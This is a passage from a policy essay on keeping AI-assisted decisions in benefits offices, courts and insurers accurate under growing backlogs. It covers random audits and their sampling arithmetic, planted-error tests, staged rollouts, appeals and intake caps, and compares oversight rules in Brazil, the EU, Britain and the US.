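| Automatic approvals, human refusals | Rises only for doubtful cases | Wrong approvals go unnoticed |
| Staged rollout with stopping conditions | Stays the same at each stage | Managers rewrite the conditions |
| Expiry dates | Stays the same | Renewal becomes routine |
| Cheap reversal | Rises with the errors found | Nobody finds the errors |
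| Independent appeal | Rises with appeals, mostly for other staff | Few people appeal |

### Sign-off, vigilance and explanations

Suppose reviewers have 200 hours a week to sign off 1,000 AI drafts, or 12 minutes for each. If the number of drafts doubles and nobody hires more reviewers, each draft gets six minutes. The records still show that a person approved every decision, as they did when Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a refusal. Sign-off also leaves somebody to blame. *Flow-by-Flow*, the August 2026 paper on capping review work, uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears responsibility for a system they don't really control.

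Sign-off can work if the institution limits the number of cases and guarantees time for each. For example, a hospital could require a second doctor to sign off on a few irreversible decisions a day. Without guaranteed time, a signature shows who is responsible for a decision but not whether anybody checked it.

An instruction to watch for mistakes is very easy to issue but takes time to follow. It also becomes harder to follow as AI improves, because human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. According to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, an employer has to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. Training in a system's typical mistakes is more useful than a general warning because it can make each check faster, but it does not give anyone more time for checking.

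Explanations also take up a busy reviewer's time, because the reviewer has to read them as well as the draft. The paper cites evidence that explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias. Linking each statement to the page that supports it is more promising. An explanation sent to the applicant takes none of the reviewer's time, and the applicant may be the person best able to spot the mistake.

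### Random audits with a protected budget

In a random audit, experienced staff pick finished decisions by lot and decide them again from the evidence, without seeing the first answer. Suppose an office has made 10,000 AI-assisted decisions. Its auditors check 300 and find 30 errors, a rate of 10%. The margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of decisions checked. With p at 0.10 and n at 300, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6.6% and 13.4%. (The factor 1.96 gives a range that should contain the true rate in about 95% of such audits.)

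The formula does not include the size of the backlog, so the same 300 checks would give almost the same precision if the office had made a million decisions instead of 10,000. At two hours each, the checks take 600 hours, which is 3% of the time needed to recheck all 10,000 decisions and 0.03% of the time needed to recheck a million.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. If one decision in 1,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. And if a minority group makes up 5% of applicants, the sample will include only about 15 of its cases, which gives a margin of about 15 points for that group. Auditors should therefore draw extra cases from the groups that an error would hurt most.

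The audit in the example corrects 30 errors and leaves about 970 in place, so the office needs a rule for what to do next. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 5% and pauses the system whenever an audit of 300 finds 23 errors or more. If the true rate is 5%, the office will pause needlessly about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, it will pause about 93% of the time.

The Home Office's check covered only 203 asylum interview summaries, a tiny share of the total, but if the experts chose them at random, they could estimate a failure rate of 20% to within about 5.5 percentage points. Inspectors have learned a good deal from samples of similar size, including the 160 automated approvals at Veterans Affairs and the 250 refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers. The more serious problem is that the Home Office tool stayed in use despite the failures the experts found.

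Audits survive a growing backlog only if managers do not reassign the auditors to clear it. Good auditors are usually experienced caseworkers, so they are the obvious people to reassign. The Home Office did not keep up its routine quality checks under the pressure of its asylum backlog. An institution can protect an audit by giving it a separate budget and having the auditors report to someone who is not judged on waiting times.

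### Planted errors and automatic logs

An audit measures the errors that get past reviewers. Supervisors can also plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. They put a draft with a known mistake into the ordinary queue, record whether the reviewer notices, and remove the draft before it can affect anyone. Airport security does something similar, using software that adds false images of weapons to scans of real bags.

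If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, give or take nine points. The test takes 20 hours of their time at 12 minutes a draft, however many real drafts they handle. Repeating the test in busy and quiet weeks would show whether a backlog lowers scrutiny, which is hard to learn any other way.

The main danger in planting mistakes to test reviewers is that the mistakes are too easy to catch, which would make reviewers look better than they are. Supervisors can reduce this risk by reusing errors that reviewers have missed before. They also need a reliable way to pull back the drafts with planted mistakes, because sending an applicant a planted refusal would be indefensible.

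Automatic logs record which tool someone used, how long the draft stayed open and what the reviewer changed. Once set up, they take almost no staff time. They do not detect errors, and an open draft does not prove that anybody read it. But if reviewers approved 400 drafts in under ten seconds each, auditors can see this in the logs and know to check those drafts. Logs fail if nobody studies them or if staff use private tools that the logs do not cover.

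### Automatic approvals, human refusals

An office can let software approve clear cases and send the rest to people, as Veterans Affairs does with survivors' claims. Suppose 60% of claims are clear approvals. People then handle 4,000 of every 10,000 claims. Their workload still rises with volume, but they have more time for each claim than if they handled all 10,000.

When AI approves claims and sends doubtful ones to staff, it can approve some wrongly, and almost nobody reports those errors. Demanding the money back later may do more harm than the original error, so the office should decide in advance when honest recipients can keep an overpayment. It also needs a time limit for human review. If doubtful claims wait a year, applicants experience the delay as a refusal but may have no decision to appeal.

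The safer outcome to automate is the one whose errors do less harm and are easier to undo. That outcome is not always approval. A wrongly granted patent burdens competitors, a wrongly cleared mammogram leaves a cancer untreated, and a wrongly approved code change can expose passwords.

### Staged rollout, stopping conditions and expiry dates

A staged rollout limits the damage from errors that testing missed. An office might use a system on a random 1% of cases, then 10%, then all of them. Before each step, the office writes down the results that would stop the rollout, such as an error rate above 5% or a rise in successful appeals. Auditing each stage takes a fixed number of hours.

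Written conditions seem to have had some effect. The Swedish screening trial had a rule for stopping if AI-supported reading found too few cancers, and Nevada's 90% accuracy requirement helped keep an unfinished tool out of use for more than a year. But Nevada's backlog was shrinking by then, so its managers were not under the greatest pressure. Managers can also rewrite a condition that becomes inconvenient, though this is harder if the institution has published it and someone outside the project makes the decision. The conditions should also cover restarting. Australia paused Robodebt in January 2017 but resumed it with the basic error still in place.

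An expiry date ends permission to use a system after, say, 12 months or at the next major software update, unless the institution renews it on the basis of a new audit. A tool then can't stay in use just because nobody has had time to question it. This safeguard has the least evidence, and it could fail if an institution comes to depend on the tool. A court that can no longer manage its caseload without AI drafts will renew permission almost regardless of the audit results. Regular practice at working without the tool would make the threat to stop using it more believable, but would take up some of the time the tool saves.

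### Reversal and appeal

An institution that can easily undo its decisions needs to check fewer of them beforehand. Software teams already work this way, and a benefits office can do something similar by continuing to pay an existing claimant until an appeal is over. This costs money when the appeal fails, but it prevents evictions and missed meals that a later back payment cannot undo. Reversing decisions takes staff time only after somebody finds an error, so this safeguard depends on audits or complaints to find errors.

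An independent appeal puts the case before someone who does not have to meet the office's targets, but most people who receive a wrong decision may never appeal. Clear reasons in the decision letter help. A rule requiring the office to re-examine similar cases after a successful appeal against a system's method would also help.

Appeal bodies can also become overloaded, as two federal appeals courts did after the US immigration board sped up its work. A government that speeds up first decisions should therefore fund the appeal body in proportion to the number of those decisions, or make the agency that makes them pay for each appeal it loses.

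### Capping the work that reviewers accept

An institution can also limit how much work enters review. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests comparing past daily workloads with the number of missed errors and later reversals, then setting the limit below the workload at which mistakes begin to rise.

Suppose an office has 100 hours a week for review, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Reviewers can finish 200 cases a week, but 260 arrive. To get through all of them, they would have to cut each review to 23 minutes. If the office caps the number of cases at 200 a week, each review still gets 30 minutes, but the backlog grows by 60 cases a week. After ten weeks the backlog is 600 cases, and a new case waits three weeks. After a year the wait is almost 16 weeks.

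An institution in this position has to accept the delay openly or reduce intake. If demand starts equal to capacity and grows 30% a year while capacity stays the same, the institution can admit only about 27% of demand after five years. Doubling the number of reviewers would postpone this shortfall by 2.6 years.

A cap therefore makes the shortage visible, though it doesn't solve it. A legislature that sees a 16-week queue can decide whether to pay for more staff. It would be harder for the legislature to notice that reviewers now spend 23 minutes on a 30-minute job.

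To reduce intake, the paper proposes limiting submissions per verified person and adding waiting time for unusually large submissions, which software would identify by counting features such as pages and patent claims. Neither step requires anyone to judge the content. In one version, submitters would have to wait at an office for two hours or more per submission. The paper includes this version only to show that such a system is possible, and does not recommend it because it would most burden disabled people and people who live far away.

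The evidence for these measures is mostly theoretical. In a simulation, the combined design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone, but the simulation's input ranges were assumptions. Most of the advantage disappeared if submitters learned to evade the page-and-claim count within about six years. The limit on submissions was more reliable, as long as running it took no resources from the reviewers.

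Patent offices have run into difficulties when trying to limit claims. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection, so the fee may have changed the form of applications more than the work they created. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

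Intake limits work better for bulk patent filings or careless bug reports than for benefits claims. A disability applicant usually files only one claim, so a limit per person would achieve nothing, and a court cannot restrict access to justice the way a journal can restrict submissions. In benefits offices and courts, a cap mainly makes the queue longer. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends protecting people in that queue by locking in their legal rights as of the day they file and by letting urgent types of case go first.

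### Brazil's Resolution 615

Laws can require any of these safeguards, but institutions under pressure can delay them, waive them or treat them as a formality. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* took effect in July 2025 and set conditions for generative AI in the courts. Judges and staff must complete training before they use it. It may only assist the judge, who must check its output and remains fully responsible for the decision. The court's internal system must automatically record any use of AI in drafting a judicial act, though the judge may choose not to mention it in the ruling. Courts must report harmful incidents within 72 hours of identifying them.

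Training and automatic registration need little extra time as cases multiply. The training itself can be substantial; Ferrari attended two courses, each lasting several full days. Personal responsibility is closer to sign-off, because it gives judges a reason to read AI drafts but not the time to read more of them.

Ferrari argues that the resolution encourages the use of courts' own AI systems by making judges fully liable when they use private subscriptions. That incentive looks weak, because the resolution's wording on responsibility is nearly the same for AI systems that courts buy.

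The risk categories also depend on judges reviewing drafts carefully. The resolution classifies drafting support as low-risk if the judge supervises and finalises the text. It classifies drawing conclusions about how the law applies to the facts as high-risk, and bans private tools from that task. But a draft ruling normally contains such conclusions, so if an overloaded judge stops checking, a tool still classified as low-risk is effectively doing high-risk work.

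Courts were slow to put the resolution into practice. On 30 September 2025, the committee that oversees it was still holding introductions and presenting its work plan (CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025)). In November the committee noted that few courts were using the national register of AI systems, and it treated its proposed AI course as guidance that judicial schools could adapt (CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025)), although training itself remained compulsory.

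The December minutes, CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), report the results of a national survey. Most courts either had not assessed their compliance or were still adapting. Of the courts, 28% had no automatic record of AI use in judicial decisions, and 44% did not store the instructions staff gave to AI. Personal accounts made up 20% of the licensing arrangements. Most projects had no performance measures, so their managers could hardly have known the error rate.

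Courts still had about three months to bring existing projects into line, so these gaps were not necessarily violations. In March 2026, CNJ's *Resolução nº 674* (2026) changed the article that sets up the committee but did not extend the courts' deadline. The council has not formally waived the safeguards, but the courts' implementation of them is weak, partly because of the shortages of specialists and infrastructure they reported.

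### The European Union: later dates for human oversight

Since May 2018, EU data protection law has generally given people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects if it rests solely on automated processing. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An institution could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the automated result, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

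The AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess benefit claims, asylum applications and evidence in court. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Institutions must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties help, but they set no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle. The Act also requires the systems to keep logs automatically, which does not get harder as volume grows.

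Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them.

| AI systems | Date when the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses such as benefits, asylum and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already in use before the rules apply | 2 August 2030 |

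The delay came from unfinished preparation more than from any backlog of decisions. The European Commission had asked two standards bodies for technical standards by April 2025, and they missed both that deadline and an extension to August. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it keeps up to date. The new law also cites late preparation by national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers expected.

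Postponing the new rules could reward institutions that adopt AI early. A private company that puts a high-risk system into use before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until it significantly changes the system's design. A company with a backlog therefore has a reason to deploy before its oversight is ready. Public authorities have to comply eventually, but they could run their existing systems for years before then.

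The law also softened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time. She thinks the AI Act overregulates, so she would not necessarily want stricter oversight, but the dates support her point about buying time.

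### Britain: permission first, challenge afterwards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* loosened the restriction on automated decisions that Britain inherited from the EU. It lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they provide four safeguards: telling people about the decision, letting them comment, giving them access to a human who can intervene, and letting them contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions.

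The new rules began on 5 February 2026, about seven weeks later than planned. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) attributes the delay to the Christmas season. The old rule restricted many automated decisions in advance, whereas the new safeguards mostly help people who challenge a decision afterwards. If few people complain, these safeguards take little staff time but also correct few errors.

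The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. That should prevent a signature on an unread decision from passing as human review. But the Act sets no minimum time or standard for the review, except that organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated assessment of a person). Ministers can define meaningful involvement further if Parliament approves.

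An institution has a reason to describe a quick check as meaningful, because the four safeguards then do not apply. The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make every asylum decision, but the stricter rules could still cover some of those decisions if caseworkers read too little of the evidence. A minister with a growing backlog could also propose a loose definition of a meaningful check, so before approving one, Parliament should ask how often reviewers catch errors and how long they spend reading each case.

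### American waivers and medical refusals

The White House budget office told federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, to apply minimum safeguards to AI that has a major influence on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system by explaining in writing why it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct a critical part of the agency's work. An agency with hundreds of thousands of people waiting could easily make that argument about a long test. The memorandum requires agencies to report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries, which outsiders can then challenge. An expiry date on each waiver, tied to a new audit, would make it harder for a temporary exception to become normal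 practice.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. If an insurer uses AI in these reviews, the system must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The law requires a human check where a mistake would deny treatment, but insurers can still automate approvals.

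The law has taken effect, but it sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could formally comply by having a doctor sign hundreds of refusals an hour. Regulators could detect this by inspecting logs and having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals. The law also leaves out many patients, because federal rules mostly govern Medicare Advantage and health plans that employers fund themselves.

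### Do safeguards prolong harmful delay?

People suffer while they wait, and every hour that staff spend on a safeguard makes the wait longer. This objection to safeguards is strongest for a small office. Suppose an office finishes 90 claims a week at two hours each, and it audits 300 decisions at the same pace. The audit takes 600 hours, which is all of the office's capacity for about 3.3 weeks, and everyone in the queue waits that much longer.

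A wrong refusal can delay an applicant far longer than the audit does. Disability appeals added 15 months on average, so wrongly refusing an extra 5% of applicants would lengthen the average wait by about as much as the audit does. The audit is therefore worthwhile if it leads the office to prevent more errors than that, and wasteful if nobody acts on the result. An office ten times as large needs the same 300 checks, so its audit adds only about two days to the wait and makes up for that delay if it prevents wrong refusals for 0.5% of applicants. Small offices that use the same system on similar cases could share one audit.

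Another version of the objection is that limited checking is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. *Flow-by-Flow* answers that the total number of serious errors matters. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, the agency issues 50% more harmful approvals than before. This is a good reply for drug approvals or patents, where mistakes harm outsiders. It is weaker for benefits, because an office that correctly pays three times as many people has also done three times as much good. For benefits, it is fairer to compare the errors and delays of the AI process with those of the manual one, which requires the office to audit both.

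The objection is a much better argument against compulsory sign-off than against audits. Reviewing every draft carefully makes everyone in the queue wait longer, and a hasty review still adds some delay while catching few errors. An office in a hurry can start by automating approvals and reversible decisions, check a fixed random sample, and leave refusals to people until it knows how often the system is wrong.
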